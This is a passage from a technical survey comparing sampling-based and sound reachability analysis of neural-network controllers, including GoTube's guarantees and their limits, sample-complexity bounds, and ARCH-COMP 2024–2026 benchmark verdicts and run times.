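The growth is linear in $n$ for boxes and quadratic for ellipsoids, much slower than the exponential growth of splitting. An analyst can also avoid this growth by fitting the shape to some of the runs and testing it on 1,375 others, though a test run may occasionally fall outside the shape.

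Fitting the set also takes time. A box needs only the smallest and largest value on each axis, but more flexible shapes need a numerical optimiser. One variant, wait-and-judge, first computes the set and then counts the samples that determine it, by removing each sample in turn and solving the problem again. Dietrich and colleagues measured about 22 minutes for wait-and-judge on the oscillator, against 10 to 15 s for the holdout method with the same number of runs. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, wait-and-judge took 5.5 hours against 35 to 50 s. Its bound was also weaker, at 0.051 compared with 0.019 for the best holdout split.

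### Padded convex hulls

None of these methods bounds how far a missed trajectory can be from the tube. Methods that do bound this distance usually measure error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in either the reachable set or the computed set to the nearest point in the other. If the Hausdorff distance is below 0.01, every reachable state is within 0.01 of the computed set, however improbable that state is.

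*Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (Lew and Pavone, 2020) introduced RandUP, one of the simplest such methods. It samples starting states and disturbances, simulates them, and takes the convex hull of the results, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. This hull converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples grows. With finitely many samples, it always stays inside that hull and so tends to be too small.

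Lew, Janson and colleagues corrected this in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021). Their algorithm, ε-RandUP, pads the hull by a fixed distance ε on all sides (ε here is not a miss probability). They bound the Hausdorff distance between the padded hull and the convex hull of the true set, with high probability. The bound requires a limit on how far apart the dynamics can drive neighbouring trajectories, and a sampling distribution that covers every part of the initial set.

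Since the method estimates a convex hull, the result can be much larger than the reachable set even with unlimited samples. For example, if a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starting states and on the right from others, the hull of its possible positions contains the obstacle, and the analysis can't prove that the robot avoids it.

### GoTube, step by step

GoTube, which entered the 2024 competition in a later version, aims for a tube that contains every trajectory. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *GoTube*, start from a ball of starting states with centre $x_0$. At each chosen time $t$ they enclose the reachable states in a ball around the trajectory that starts in $x_0$. The radius has to be at least the largest distance of any trajectory from this central one:

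$$m^*_t = \max_{x} d_t(x), \qquad d_t(x) = \|\xi(t,x) - \xi(t,x_0)\|.$$

GoTube first samples starting states on the surface of the initial ball and simulates their trajectories. Sampling the surface is enough because trajectories of a smooth differential equation never merge, so the boundary of the initial ball becomes the boundary of the reachable set. If $\bar m$ is the largest distance among the samples, the tube gets radius $\mu \bar m$, where $\mu > 1$ is a tightness setting. With $\mu = 1.1$, the tube is 10 percent wider than the samples require, and the remaining steps check whether that is wide enough.

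For each sample, GoTube computes a stretching factor $\lambda_x$, the rate at which a small shift of the starting state grows by time $t$. This requires solving a differential equation for an $n \times n$ matrix next to the trajectory itself, so a run with twelve state variables carries 144 extra variables. The stretching factor also changes from place to place, and GoTube estimates a limit $\Delta\lambda$ on how fast it changes. At a distance $r$ from the sample, the stretching factor is then at most $\lambda_x + \Delta\lambda\, r$, and a trajectory from there can be further out than the sample's by at most $(\lambda_x + \Delta\lambda\, r)\,r$. Setting this equal to the remaining slack gives

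$$\lambda_x r + \Delta\lambda\, r^2 = \mu \bar m - d_t(x).$$

The solution $r$ is the radius of a cap around the sample on the surface of the ball. If the estimates are right, no trajectory that starts in the cap leaves the tube at time $t$. For example, if $\bar m = 1$, $\mu = 1.1$, $\lambda_x = 2$ and $\Delta\lambda = 5$, a sample that ends at distance 0.8 gets a cap of radius 0.116. The sample that ends furthest out, at distance 1, gets a cap of radius 0.045.

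Finally, GoTube adds up how much of the surface the caps cover and computes the probability that the unknown worst starting state is in at least one of them. It adds more samples until this probability, combined with the uncertainty of the estimated slopes, reaches the confidence level. The guarantee has the form

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mu \bar m \ge m^*_t\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This explains why the competition report gives a confidence level for GoTube but no miss probability. The formula guarantees that nothing leaves the ball, except in a fraction $\delta$ of sample draws. But the guarantee covers only one instant, and at 90 percent confidence the error probabilities for the pendulum's 20 control steps could add up to more than 1.

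Users can shorten the computation by accepting lower confidence. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, version 2.0 can start with a quick low-confidence run and stop if the result is "falsified" or "unknown", so that only a "verified" result has to be confirmed with more samples. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) used only 80 percent confidence and $\mu = 1.1$ on simulated walking robots and pendulums. It uses the tube to decide when an expert controller should take over from one still in training, and a loose guarantee may be good enough for that.

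Sampling only the surface can miss the farthest trajectory in a sample-and-hold loop, because trajectories there can merge. Suppose the plant $\dot x = u$ has a control period of 1 s and starting states in $[-1, 1]$, and the network outputs 0 at $x = -1$, 0 and 1, but 3 at $x = 0.5$. After one period, the trajectories from the two ends are still at distance 1 from the central trajectory, while the one from 0.5 is at distance 3.5. The 2021 experiments used networks that react continuously, so the argument for sampling only the surface held there. Version 2.0 accepts any neural controller, and for a sample-and-hold loop it would have to sample the interior as well.

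### Whether the estimated slopes support the guarantee

GoTube developed out of a method with stronger guarantees. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) computed the cap radii from interval arithmetic, which gives true upper bounds on the stretching. The only random element was whether the caps contained the worst starting state. When the GoTube team implemented this method, it took too long even for a simple car model. GoTube is faster largely because it replaces the interval bounds with estimates from samples.

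To get $\Delta\lambda$, GoTube takes random pairs of starting states, divides the difference in their stretching factors by the distance between them, and fits a distribution to the largest slopes. It uses a high quantile of this distribution as $\Delta\lambda$, so a random pair of states is unlikely to have a steeper slope. But the proof applies $\Delta\lambda$ to the pair made up of a sample and the worst starting state, where trajectories spread the most. Because that state is not drawn at random, the slopes around it may well be unusual.

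Suppose the stretching is constant except on a patch that makes up 0.01 percent of the surface, where it rises steeply. There is an 82 percent chance that a thousand random pairs all miss this patch. If they do, the estimated slope is zero, the caps come out large, and GoTube can report 99 percent confidence for a tube that excludes every trajectory that starts in the patch. The estimate is reasonable when stretching varies smoothly over the ball, but the algorithm does not check this. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), which discusses GoTube among methods of this type, also notes that sampled estimates of such constants are generally not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

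The proof also requires many samples at high confidence. To allow for random error, it lowers the fitted distribution curve by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of independent slope measurements and $\alpha = 1 - \sqrt{1-\delta}$. It then takes the slope at which the lowered curve reaches $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. At 99 percent confidence this level is 0.995, and the lowered curve can reach it only if $n$ is above about 105,000. For the car model, Gruenbacher and colleagues report a tube at 99 percent confidence from 20,000 samples. These form at most 10,000 separate pairs, for which the lowered curve never rises above 0.984, so the formula yields no finite slope. At 90 percent confidence, about 560 measurements are enough.

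GoTube's confidence level is therefore better read as a plausible estimate than as a proven probability. An analyst who wants a firm guarantee can test the finished tube on 1,375 fresh runs from the whole initial set. If all of them stay inside, the miss probability is at most 1 percent with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, regardless of how the stretching behaves. This guarantee is weaker than GoTube's stated one but rests on fewer assumptions.

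### Why covering a surface takes so many samples

Caps quickly become useless as the dimension grows. The simplest case is a plant that stretches the initial ball equally in all directions. Every trajectory from the surface then ends at the same distance from the centre, $\Delta\lambda$ is zero, and with $\mu = 1.1$ each cap's radius is a tenth of the ball's. The table gives the share of the surface that one cap covers and the number of samples needed for a 99.5 percent probability that some cap contains the worst starting state.

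| State variables | Share of the surface per cap | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 160 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2,100 |
| 4 | 0.021% | 25,000 |
| 6 | 0.00017% | 3.1 million |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ % | 4.5 trillion |

Each additional state variable multiplies the number of samples by somewhat more than ten. A tighter tube also requires more samples. Halving the slack from 10 to 5 percent halves the radius of each cap, which doubles the number of samples in two dimensions and multiplies it by about 2,000 in twelve. Starting from a ball also enlarges the initial set, since most benchmarks specify a box. The smallest ball around a square has 1.6 times the square's area, but the smallest ball around a twelve-dimensional cube has about 970 times the cube's volume.

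Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples tends to become very large for small $\mu$ and $\delta$ and that the dimension affects performance exponentially, but they argue that overestimation by sound tools was the bigger obstacle in their experiments. The older method with interval bounds scales even worse in theory. Its bound on the number of iterations grows as the ratio of the ball's radius to the smallest cap's radius, raised to the power $2n$.

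A cleverer method might conceivably avoid the exponential growth. In July 2026 Liu and colleagues proved that none can, under certain conditions. They consider a plant whose trajectories separate by at most a factor $e^{LT}$ over a run of length $T$, and an initial set with the volume of a ball of radius $R$. The goal is a set within Hausdorff distance $r$ of the true one. If the number of independent samples satisfies

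$$N < \frac{1}{2^{n+1}}\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{r}\right)^{n} \ln\frac{1}{2\delta},$$

then every method fails on at least one problem of this kind with a probability above $\delta$. For $R = 1$, $r = 0.1$, $LT = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the threshold is about 1,200 samples in two dimensions and 260 trillion in twelve. A run twice as long multiplies it by 7 in two dimensions and by 163,000 in twelve. So long runs have a cost for this family as well, though for a different reason than in sound tools.

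Liu and colleagues also prove that a number of samples that grows with the same exponent is enough to put every reachable state within $r$ of the estimate. The two results agree on the rate of growth but don't determine the exact number needed. In the two-dimensional example, about 290,000 samples are enough.

The proof of the lower bound compares two initial sets that are identical except for a small hole in one of them. A method that uses only the end states can't distinguish the two sets until a sample lands in the region of the hole. This argument doesn't apply to a competition benchmark, where the analyst knows the initial set exactly. But the exponential growth remains even when the initial set is a known ball, because of the hidden overshoots that Dietrich and colleagues described.

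The theorem also doesn't cover methods that choose new samples based on earlier results. Liu and colleagues tested one of these, Lew and Pavone's adversarial sampling, which shifts starting states to push the end states outward. They used simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints under a conventional tracking controller. Their fitted error curves imply the following increases in the number of runs for each halving of the Hausdorff error.

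| State variables | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

They conclude that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Over the range they tested, it did slightly better than that, because the error also fell at a faster rate. But the factor still rises steeply with the dimension.

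### Simulators and surrogates

For methods that bound the miss probability, the running time often depends mostly on the simulator. CartPole has 500 control steps per run, so 1,375 runs need 687,500 network evaluations, which takes little compute for a network of competition size. The runs are independent, so a GPU can also process them in parallel. With a detailed simulator that takes 1 s per run, the same test takes 23 minutes on a single machine, and the 138,149 runs for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ take 38 hours. Larger networks and more state variables slow down each run but don't change the number of runs the test requires.

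Some methods need extra computation because they use a surrogate, a learned model that stands in for the loop. Hashemi and colleagues train a neural network on sampled trajectories to predict all later states from the starting state. They then compute the surrogate's reachable set with star sets, the same sound method that NNV uses, and enlarge the result by a conformal margin that covers the surrogate's errors. The sound step can be slow for some of the same reasons as sound tools, including that the number of pieces can double at each neuron if the analysis is exact. But it passes through a single network once instead of alternating between network and plant, so the error can't compound over control steps as it does in a closed loop.

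The surrogate's accuracy determines how large the margin has to be. Training usually minimizes the mean squared error, which can leave a few runs with very large errors, and the conformal rule sets the margin from the high end of the ranked errors. Hashemi and colleagues therefore train the network to reduce a high quantile of the error directly.

They also widen the margin to allow for differences between the simulator and the real system. If the probability of any event can differ by up to 0.02 between the two, a claim of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ about the real system requires a miss probability of about 0.03 in simulation. With 1,000 calibration runs, the margin then comes from around the 970th score instead of the 951st. If the difference can be 0.05 or more, no number of runs is enough for that claim.

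## ARCH-COMP results side by side

Statistical and sound tools have run together in the competition only once, in 2024. That year the Viennese company DatenVorsprung entered GoTube 2.0, the first statistical tool in the neural control category, which joined the sound tools CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV. GoTube was absent the following year, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) listed the same four sound tools plus immrax. In 2026 NNV dropped out as well.

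The benchmarks and the server have stayed the same since 2024, so the sound tools' later times can also be compared with GoTube's. All three reports list an AMD EPYC 7742 processor with 64 cores and 995 GB of memory. They list no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can use one. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) explains that developers upload their tool with instructions for building its software environment, and the server runs it in a container. The developers can then check the results and revise the submission before publication.

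Results from before 2024 are harder to compare. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) covered three sound tools and ten benchmarks. A year later the organisers changed three of the ten specifications and added two benchmarks, navigation and CartPole.

### The twelve benchmarks

The table gives the number of hidden layers times the neurons in each. TORA has two rows because its controllers have different tasks.

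| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Control period | Horizon | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 0.05 s | 1 s | Angle in [0, 1] from 0.5 s on |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | nine of 5 × 20 | 1 s | 10 s | Over 100 ft above or below another aircraft |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 3 × 100 | 1 s | 20 s | All variables within ±2 |
| TORA, sigmoid and ReLU/tanh | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.5 s | 5 s | Reach a goal box |
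| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 0.2 s | 10 s | Reach a goal box |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 × 25 | 0.05 or 0.02 s | 1 or 0.4 s | All variables inside a box |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 1 s | 40 s | Speed limit that depends on distance |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 0.2 s | 6 s | Avoid an obstacle, reach a goal |
| CartPole | 4 | not given | 0.02 s | 10 s | Position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 from 8 s on |
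| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 0.1 s | 5 s | Safe distance to the car ahead |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | 3 s | Avoid an unsafe box |
| Airplane | 12 | not given | 0.1 s | 2 s | Sideways position and three angles within ±1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | 5 s | Settle at an altitude of 0.94 to 1.06 |

Most controller sizes come from the competition reports, which do not give them for the airplane and CartPole. The double pendulum's comes from JuliaReach's *Inverted Two-Link Pendulum*. JuliaReach's *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)* gives 100 neurons per layer for all three TORA controllers, but the competition reports give 20 for two of them.

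VerticalCAS is an aircraft collision avoidance system. Every second, one of its networks picks an advisory such as "do not climb", and the pilot responds with one of up to three vertical accelerations. The tools simplify this by assuming that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one. These two cases and four starting climb rates make eight instances. TORA has three controllers, and the double pendulum and the navigation robot have two each, so the twelve benchmarks contain 23 instances.

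The double pendulum's controllers have confusing names, because the "more robust" network fails its requirement, which is tighter than the one for the "less robust" network.

### Verdicts and times

The next table shows every instance except VerticalCAS. A tick means verified, a cross falsified and a question mark unknown. An asterisk marks a proof for a smaller initial set, and a dash means the tool has no entry. GoTube's ticks hold at 90 percent confidence. Times are in seconds. For CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, the result before the slash is from 2024 and the one after it is from 2026. The GoTube and NNV results are all from 2024.

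| Instance | GoTube | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | ✓ 2.2 | ✓ 3.7 / 4.1 | ✓ 0.6 / 0.6 | ✓ 14 / 4.1 | ✓ 471 |
| TORA, ReLU | ✓ 5.0 | ✓ 15 / 9.0 | ✓ 2.8 / 2.9 | ✓ 184 / 66 | ✓ 20 |
| TORA, sigmoid | ✓ 1.4 | ✓ 9.0 / 4.7 | ✓ 6.2 / 7.1 | ✓ 1.3 / 0.1 | ✓ 411 |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | ✓ 2.6 | ✓ 12 / 2.4 | ✓ 5.8 / 5.9 | ✓ 0.2 / 0.1 | ✓ 282 |
| Unicycle | ✓ 3.5 | ✓ 7.9 / 8.0 | ✓ 9.7 / 11 | ✓ 37 / 7.1 | ? |
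| Double pendulum, less robust | ✓ 5.7 | ? 5.8 / ? 5.6 | ✓ 68 / 67 | ✓ 1,520 / 825 | ? |
| Double pendulum, more robust | ✗ (tube) 1.2 | ✗ 4.4 / 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 / 1.2 | ✗ 1.0 / 0.4 | ? |
| Spacecraft docking | ✓* 54 | ? 80 / ? 95 | – | ✓* 4.0 / ? 7.5 | ? |
| Navigation, standard | ✓ 5.0 | ? 8.4 / ✓ 412 | ✓ 130 / 135 | ? | ? |
| Navigation, robust | ✓ 5.0 | ✓ 14 / 2.3 | ✓ 21 / 22 | ✓ 4.5 / 7.6 | ✓ 1,903 |
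| CartPole | ✓ 40 | ✓* 26 / ✓* 227 | ? 6.2 / ? 6.5 | – | ? |
| Adaptive cruise control | ✓ 90 | ✓ 4.7 / 3.2 | ✓ 2.6 / 2.9 | ✓ 0.8 / 0.5 | ✓ 25 |
| Attitude control | ✓ 11 | ✓ 6.5 / 5.2 | ✓ 3.3 / 3.2 | ✓ 4.5 / 7.2 | ? |
| Airplane | ✗ 1.9 | ✗ 11 / 6.8 | ✗ 6.6 / 6.1 | ✗ 2.4 / 1.9 | ✗ 8.3 |
| Quadrotor | ✓ 7.9 | ✓ 215 / 33 | ✓ 3,465 / 3,466 | ✓* 10 / ? 9.5 | ? |

JuliaReach proved the docking and quadrotor properties for the same smaller initial sets in 2024 and 2026. Its 2026 results look worse only because its developers now report the result for each full benchmark as unknown.

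On VerticalCAS, the tools found three instances safe and five unsafe. GoTube took 2.2 to 3.8 s per instance, and NNV took about the same. CORA and CROWN-Reach needed less than 0.3 s in 2024, and JuliaReach needed at most 0.01 s, though it ran only the four instances with the middle acceleration.

immrax has results for six instances in 2026. It verified adaptive cruise control in 0.12 s, TORA's sigmoid and ReLU/tanh controllers in 0.04 s each and the robust navigation network in 33 s. It falsified the single pendulum and attitude control in under a second, but for a controller that reacts continuously. Sasaki and colleagues are inconsistent about attitude control. Their results table and summary treat immrax's run as a falsification, whereas the paragraph on the run itself calls the benchmark verified.

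In 2024, GoTube settled 22 of the 23 instances on full initial sets, CROWN-Reach 21, CORA 19, and JuliaReach and NNV 15 each. Together, the sound tools settled 21, all except CartPole and docking. No sound tool settled those two in 2026 either.

### Where sampling was faster

GoTube was much faster than every sound tool on three instances in 2024. On the quadrotor it took 7.9 s, compared with 215 s for CORA and 3,465 s for CROWN-Reach. On the less robust double pendulum it took 5.7 s, compared with 68 s for CROWN-Reach and 1,520 s for JuliaReach. On the standard navigation network it took 5.0 s, compared with 130 s for CROWN-Reach, the only sound tool to succeed that year. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into hundreds of pieces on these problems.

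On most of the other benchmarks, the fastest sound tool was at least as fast as GoTube. CROWN-Reach verified the single pendulum and attitude control in about a third of GoTube's time, and JuliaReach verified TORA's ReLU/tanh controller in a tenth. The sound tools had their largest lead on adaptive cruise control, which took GoTube 90 s and JuliaReach 0.8 s. Even NNV, often the slowest tool, was more than three times as fast as GoTube there.

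This pattern is hard to see in a total over all benchmarks. On the thirteen instances in the table that both tools settled, CROWN-Reach took 62 minutes and GoTube took 2.4. The quadrotor accounts for 93 percent of CROWN-Reach's time. Without it, CROWN-Reach took 258 seconds and GoTube took 135.

GoTube's running time differs from CROWN-Reach's mainly in being more predictable. On full initial sets, GoTube took between 0.07 and 0.36 s per control step for every property it verified, except adaptive cruise control. CROWN-Reach's time per control step ranged from 0.03 s on the single pendulum to 69 s on the quadrotor. CartPole and the unicycle both have four state variables, but CartPole's network acts ten times as often, and GoTube took eleven times as long on it.

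The difference is clearest on the two navigation networks, which are the same size. GoTube took 5.0 s for each, because a network that is hard to enclose takes no longer to simulate. CROWN-Reach took six times as long for the standard network as for the one trained to be robust, and CORA took 180 times as long in 2026.

The long time for adaptive cruise control probably comes from checking the requirement rather than running the simulations. Most benchmarks compare single variables with fixed limits. In adaptive cruise control, the required gap depends on the following car's speed, so the tool has to bound a combination of variables over the whole tube. Docking also has a combined requirement, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give separate GoTube times for it. Computing the trajectories for the full initial set took 4.1 s, whereas checking the safety property on a set with half the radius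 took 54 s. The cruise control property is not tight, since the following car would still have about 15 m more than the required gap after 5 s if it held its speed.

GoTube's speed on the quadrotor is surprising, because the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the dimension. One reason for the speed is that only six of the twelve variables start out uncertain. The other is probably the tightness setting $\mu$, which DatenVorsprung gives in its submitted code but not in the report. Suppose a plant stretches the initial ball equally in all directions. In six dimensions and at 90 percent confidence, covering the worst starting state then takes about 1.8 million samples if the tube is 10 percent wider than the samples require, but only 22 if it is twice as wide as they require. GoTube needs more than 22 samples for its slope estimates anyway. The wider tube can still prove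 the property if the controller has brought all trajectories close together by the time the altitude has to be between 0.94 and 1.06.

### CartPole and docking

CartPole is the only instance that GoTube alone verified on the full initial set. CORA's proof covers a smaller set, and CROWN-Reach and NNV returned "unknown". No sound proof covers the full set, so GoTube's result is supported only by its 90 percent confidence.

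No tool has verified docking on the full set. GoTube's results table has a tick for it, with the remark "trajectories only", but this means the tool could compute a tube at every time step using a looser tightness setting, not that the tube proved the property.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, the only requirement of its kind in the competition. The spacecraft's speed has to satisfy

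$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}, \qquad n = 0.001027,$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are its coordinates relative to the craft it approaches. The margin is also very thin from the start. In the nearest corner of the initial set, both coordinates are 70 and both velocities can be 0.28. The speed there is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an overestimate of 2 percent is enough to lose the proof before the network has acted even once.

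GoTube may also have trouble with this benchmark because it starts from a ball instead of a box. If we rescale the axes to turn the docking box into a cube, the smallest ball around it contains a speed of 0.56 at the central starting position, where the limit is 0.46, so the property fails at time zero whatever the controller does. A ball with half the radius contains speeds only up to 0.28 and lies entirely within the limit. If GoTube 2.0 still builds its initial set this way, that would explain why it could verify only the half-size version.

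### Whether GoTube contradicted a sound verdict

Of GoTube's 22 verdicts on full initial sets, 21 can be checked against a sound tool's conclusive verdict on the same loop from the same year, and all 21 agree.

- **Verified by GoTube and by at least one sound tool (14 instances):** the single pendulum, all three TORA controllers, the unicycle, the less robust double pendulum, both navigation networks, adaptive cruise control, attitude control, the quadrotor, and VerticalCAS at the slowest climb rate under both pilot rules and at the next one under the middle rule.
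- **Falsified by GoTube and by at least one sound tool (7 instances):** the airplane, the more robust double pendulum and the remaining five VerticalCAS instances.
- **Verified by GoTube alone (1 instance):** CartPole.

immrax's falsifications of the single pendulum and attitude control in 2025 and 2026 are not counterexamples to GoTube's verdicts, since immrax leaves out the sample-and-hold. Every other sound tool that settled these two benchmarks verified them.

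This agreement is weaker evidence for GoTube than it may seem. The dangerous error is verifying a false property, and only the seven instances with false properties could have exposed it. A tool that wrongly verified 35 percent of false properties would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all seven right. Five of the seven are also variants of the same aircraft encounter, so they are even less informative.

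The violations were also easy to find. CROWN-Reach found all seven by simulating individual runs, taking about 0.03 s for each VerticalCAS instance. A property that fails only from a small corner of the initial set would be a harder test. The single pendulum becomes such a test if its starting angles range up to 1.2, as they did in the 2023 competition, before GoTube took part.

GoTube also computes its tube only at chosen time steps, so it can miss a violation between two steps. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention the chosen time steps in the captions of seven of GoTube's fourteen plots. No such violation can occur for the 14 properties that sound tools also proved, but CartPole has no sound proof.

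### Falsified by a tube

GoTube's result for the more robust double pendulum is listed as "falsified (tube)". The report does not define this term, but it presumably means that the computed tube, rather than a simulated trajectory, left the permitted region. A tube leaving the region is much weaker evidence than a counterexample, because the tube is wider than the set of trajectories it encloses.

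The requirement here is that all four variables stay within ±1.5. Suppose that at some moment one of the angular velocities is 1.0 on the central trajectory, and the sampled run furthest from that trajectory is at distance 0.47. No sampled run then exceeds 1.47, and all of them satisfy the requirement. But with $\mu = 1.1$, the tube has a radius of 0.517 and reaches 1.517, beyond the limit. The furthest run may not have a high velocity at all. It may differ from the central one mainly in an angle, but the tube's cross-section is a ball, which extends equally far in every direction. Higher confidence only makes the tube more likely to contain every trajectory, and does not make any trajectory more likely to come near its edge.

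A sound tool in the same position would return "unknown", because only an actual violating trajectory counts as a falsification. On this double pendulum, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found such a trajectory, starting with both angles and both angular velocities at 1.3. JuliaReach's validated run, which allows for numerical error, leaves the box within eighteen control periods. CORA also confirmed a violating run. The other tools' runs therefore show that GoTube's verdict was correct.

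The airplane may be a similar case, although the results table does not mark it "(tube)". Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that GoTube built its tube only for the first time step, because the set already violated the specification. The airplane's three angles start anywhere from 0 to 1 and may not exceed 1, so almost any enlargement of the initial box breaks the limit immediately. JuliaReach's validated run from the top corner of that box takes up to seven control periods to violate the specification, in the sideways position.

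### How the gap moved by 2026

CORA improved the most. Its time on the quadrotor fell from 215 s in 2024 to 30 s in 2025 and was 33 s in 2026. GoTube's 2024 run is now about four times as fast as the fastest sound proof of this property, down from 27 times. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for all benchmarks in 2025, so much of the original gap probably came from settings rather than the extra computation needed for a sound guarantee. The comparison also favours the sound tools somewhat, because GoTube's developers have not submitted a newer version.

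CORA also verified the standard navigation network for the first time in 2025. It does so by recursively splitting the initial set. In 2026 the verification took 412 s, three times as long as CROWN-Reach and 82 times as long as GoTube. On the robust network, CORA's time fell from 14 to 2.3 s, less than half of GoTube's 5.0 s. JuliaReach was already slightly faster than GoTube on that network in 2024.

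CROWN-Reach's times have hardly changed in three years. It still has the fastest sound proofs for the less robust double pendulum and the standard navigation network, so GoTube remains about 12 times faster on the first and 27 times faster on the second. NNV became several times faster in 2025 (its time on the single pendulum fell from 471 to 99 s), but it settled no additional instances before it dropped out.

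JuliaReach's run times vary between years for reasons unrelated to its method. It uses the same 72 boxes for the less robust double pendulum every year, but the analysis took 1,520 s in 2024, 2,399 s in 2025 and 825 s in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues explain that updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code, and that the developers then reworked their Taylor model libraries. A twofold or threefold difference between two tools is therefore too small to count for or against either approach. GoTube's lead on the unicycle, 3.5 s against 7.1 s for JuliaReach in 2026, falls in this range, but its lead on the double pendulum and its deficit on adaptive cruise control are larger.

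On CartPole, CORA's time rose from 26 s in 2024 to 241 s in 2025 and 227 s in 2026, most likely because it now verifies a larger initial set. Since 2025, that set has been 40 percent as wide as the benchmark's in each of the four variables, so its cart positions span 0.08. In the 2024 plot, the cart positions span only about 0.02 to 0.03 all the way from the initial set to the goal. The larger set is still only 2.6 percent of the benchmark's initial set by volume.

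## How tight the computed sets are

The ARCH-COMP reports give verdicts and running times but no common measure of tightness. A "verified" verdict means only that the computed set was tight enough for one requirement. In 2026, for example, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the single pendulum's angle stays in range. The requirement doesn't restrict the angular velocity, so one tool's enclosure could be twice as wide as another's in that dimension and both tools would still get the same verdict.

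Evidence on tightness comes from papers on individual methods, most of which compare the volumes of the computed sets. The true reachable set is rarely available for comparison.

### What each measure hides

Small errors in width become large errors in volume when there are many state variables. A box that is 10 percent too wide on every axis has $1.1^n$ times the correct volume in $n$ dimensions, which is 1.2 times in two dimensions, 3.1 times in twelve and about 956 times in seventy-two. Taking the $n$-th root of a volume ratio corrects for this and gives the average factor per axis by which one set is wider than the other.

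Taking the logarithm of the volume turns these ratios into differences. With natural logarithms, the same 10 percent error adds 1.1 in twelve dimensions and 6.9 in seventy-two. Log-volumes are easier to plot, but they still depend on the number of variables and on the units. Measuring one position in centimetres instead of metres adds 4.6 to the log-volume without changing the set. A log-volume of −40 for one robot and −5 for another therefore doesn't show which analysis was tighter.

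Volume also weights all directions equally, although a requirement can depend on some more than others. For the pendulum, an enclosure with the exact angle range but twice the true velocity range has double the necessary volume and still proves the property, while one that is 3 percent too wide in the angle has almost the correct volume but could fail to prove it. Volume is also uninformative for flat sets. The competition's quadrotor starts with six of its twelve variables at zero, so its initial set has zero volume, and any enclosure with some width in all six of those directions is infinitely larger by this measure.

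Widths per axis are easier to interpret and suit requirements that limit one variable at a time, but they don't show how the variables are related. If the pendulum drifted for one second at constant velocity, its starting rectangle would become a slanted parallelogram with an area of 0.035. The smallest box around it has the same width on each axis but an area of 0.075, so more than half of the box is unreachable.

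A fourth measure is the Hausdorff distance to the convex hull of many simulated end states, which stands in for the unknown true set. This hull can be a poor substitute in high dimensions. Suppose the true set is a twelve-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and 10,000 end states are spread uniformly over it. On each axis, the samples span about 99.98 percent of the true width. But a corner is extreme in all twelve variables at once. At the corner $(1, \dots, 1)$ the coordinates add up to 12, while the largest sum among the samples is typically about 9.6. The corner is then at least

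$$\frac{12 - 9.6}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.7$$

away from the hull. Measured this way, a perfect enclosure would appear to be 0.7 too large, on a cube of side 1. In two dimensions the corresponding error is only about 0.008. The hull can also err in the other direction. If the true set has a gap or a hollow, the hull fills it, and an enclosure that wrongly includes the gap looks tight.

### Why a statistical set can be too small

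Smaller sets score better on all four measures, which makes sense only if the sets contain every reachable state. A statistical set may leave some out, and in high dimensions it can do so while being almost as wide as the true set on every axis. Suppose the end states are spread uniformly over a twelve-dimensional box. A concentric box of the same proportions that contains 90 percent of them has sides only 0.9 percent shorter, since $0.9^{1/12} = 0.991$. In two dimensions, the sides would be 5 percent shorter.

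The missing 10 percent lies in a thin layer along the edges and corners of the true box, where at least one variable is in the outermost 0.44 percent of its range, at one end or the other. These states are also the most likely to violate a limit. For example, if the true angle range is ±1.005 and the limit is ±1, the smaller box stays within the limit even though the true set exceeds it.

The difference grows if the controller drives most trajectories towards the centre. Suppose each variable starts uniformly in $[-1, 1]$ and ends at the cube of its starting value. The reachable set is still the whole box, but a concentric box with 27 percent less volume now contains 90 percent of the end states. A statistical method that reports this smaller box meets its guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but it would rank ahead of a sound tool that computed the reachable set exactly if the two were compared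 by volume.

### GoTube and the Lagrangian tools

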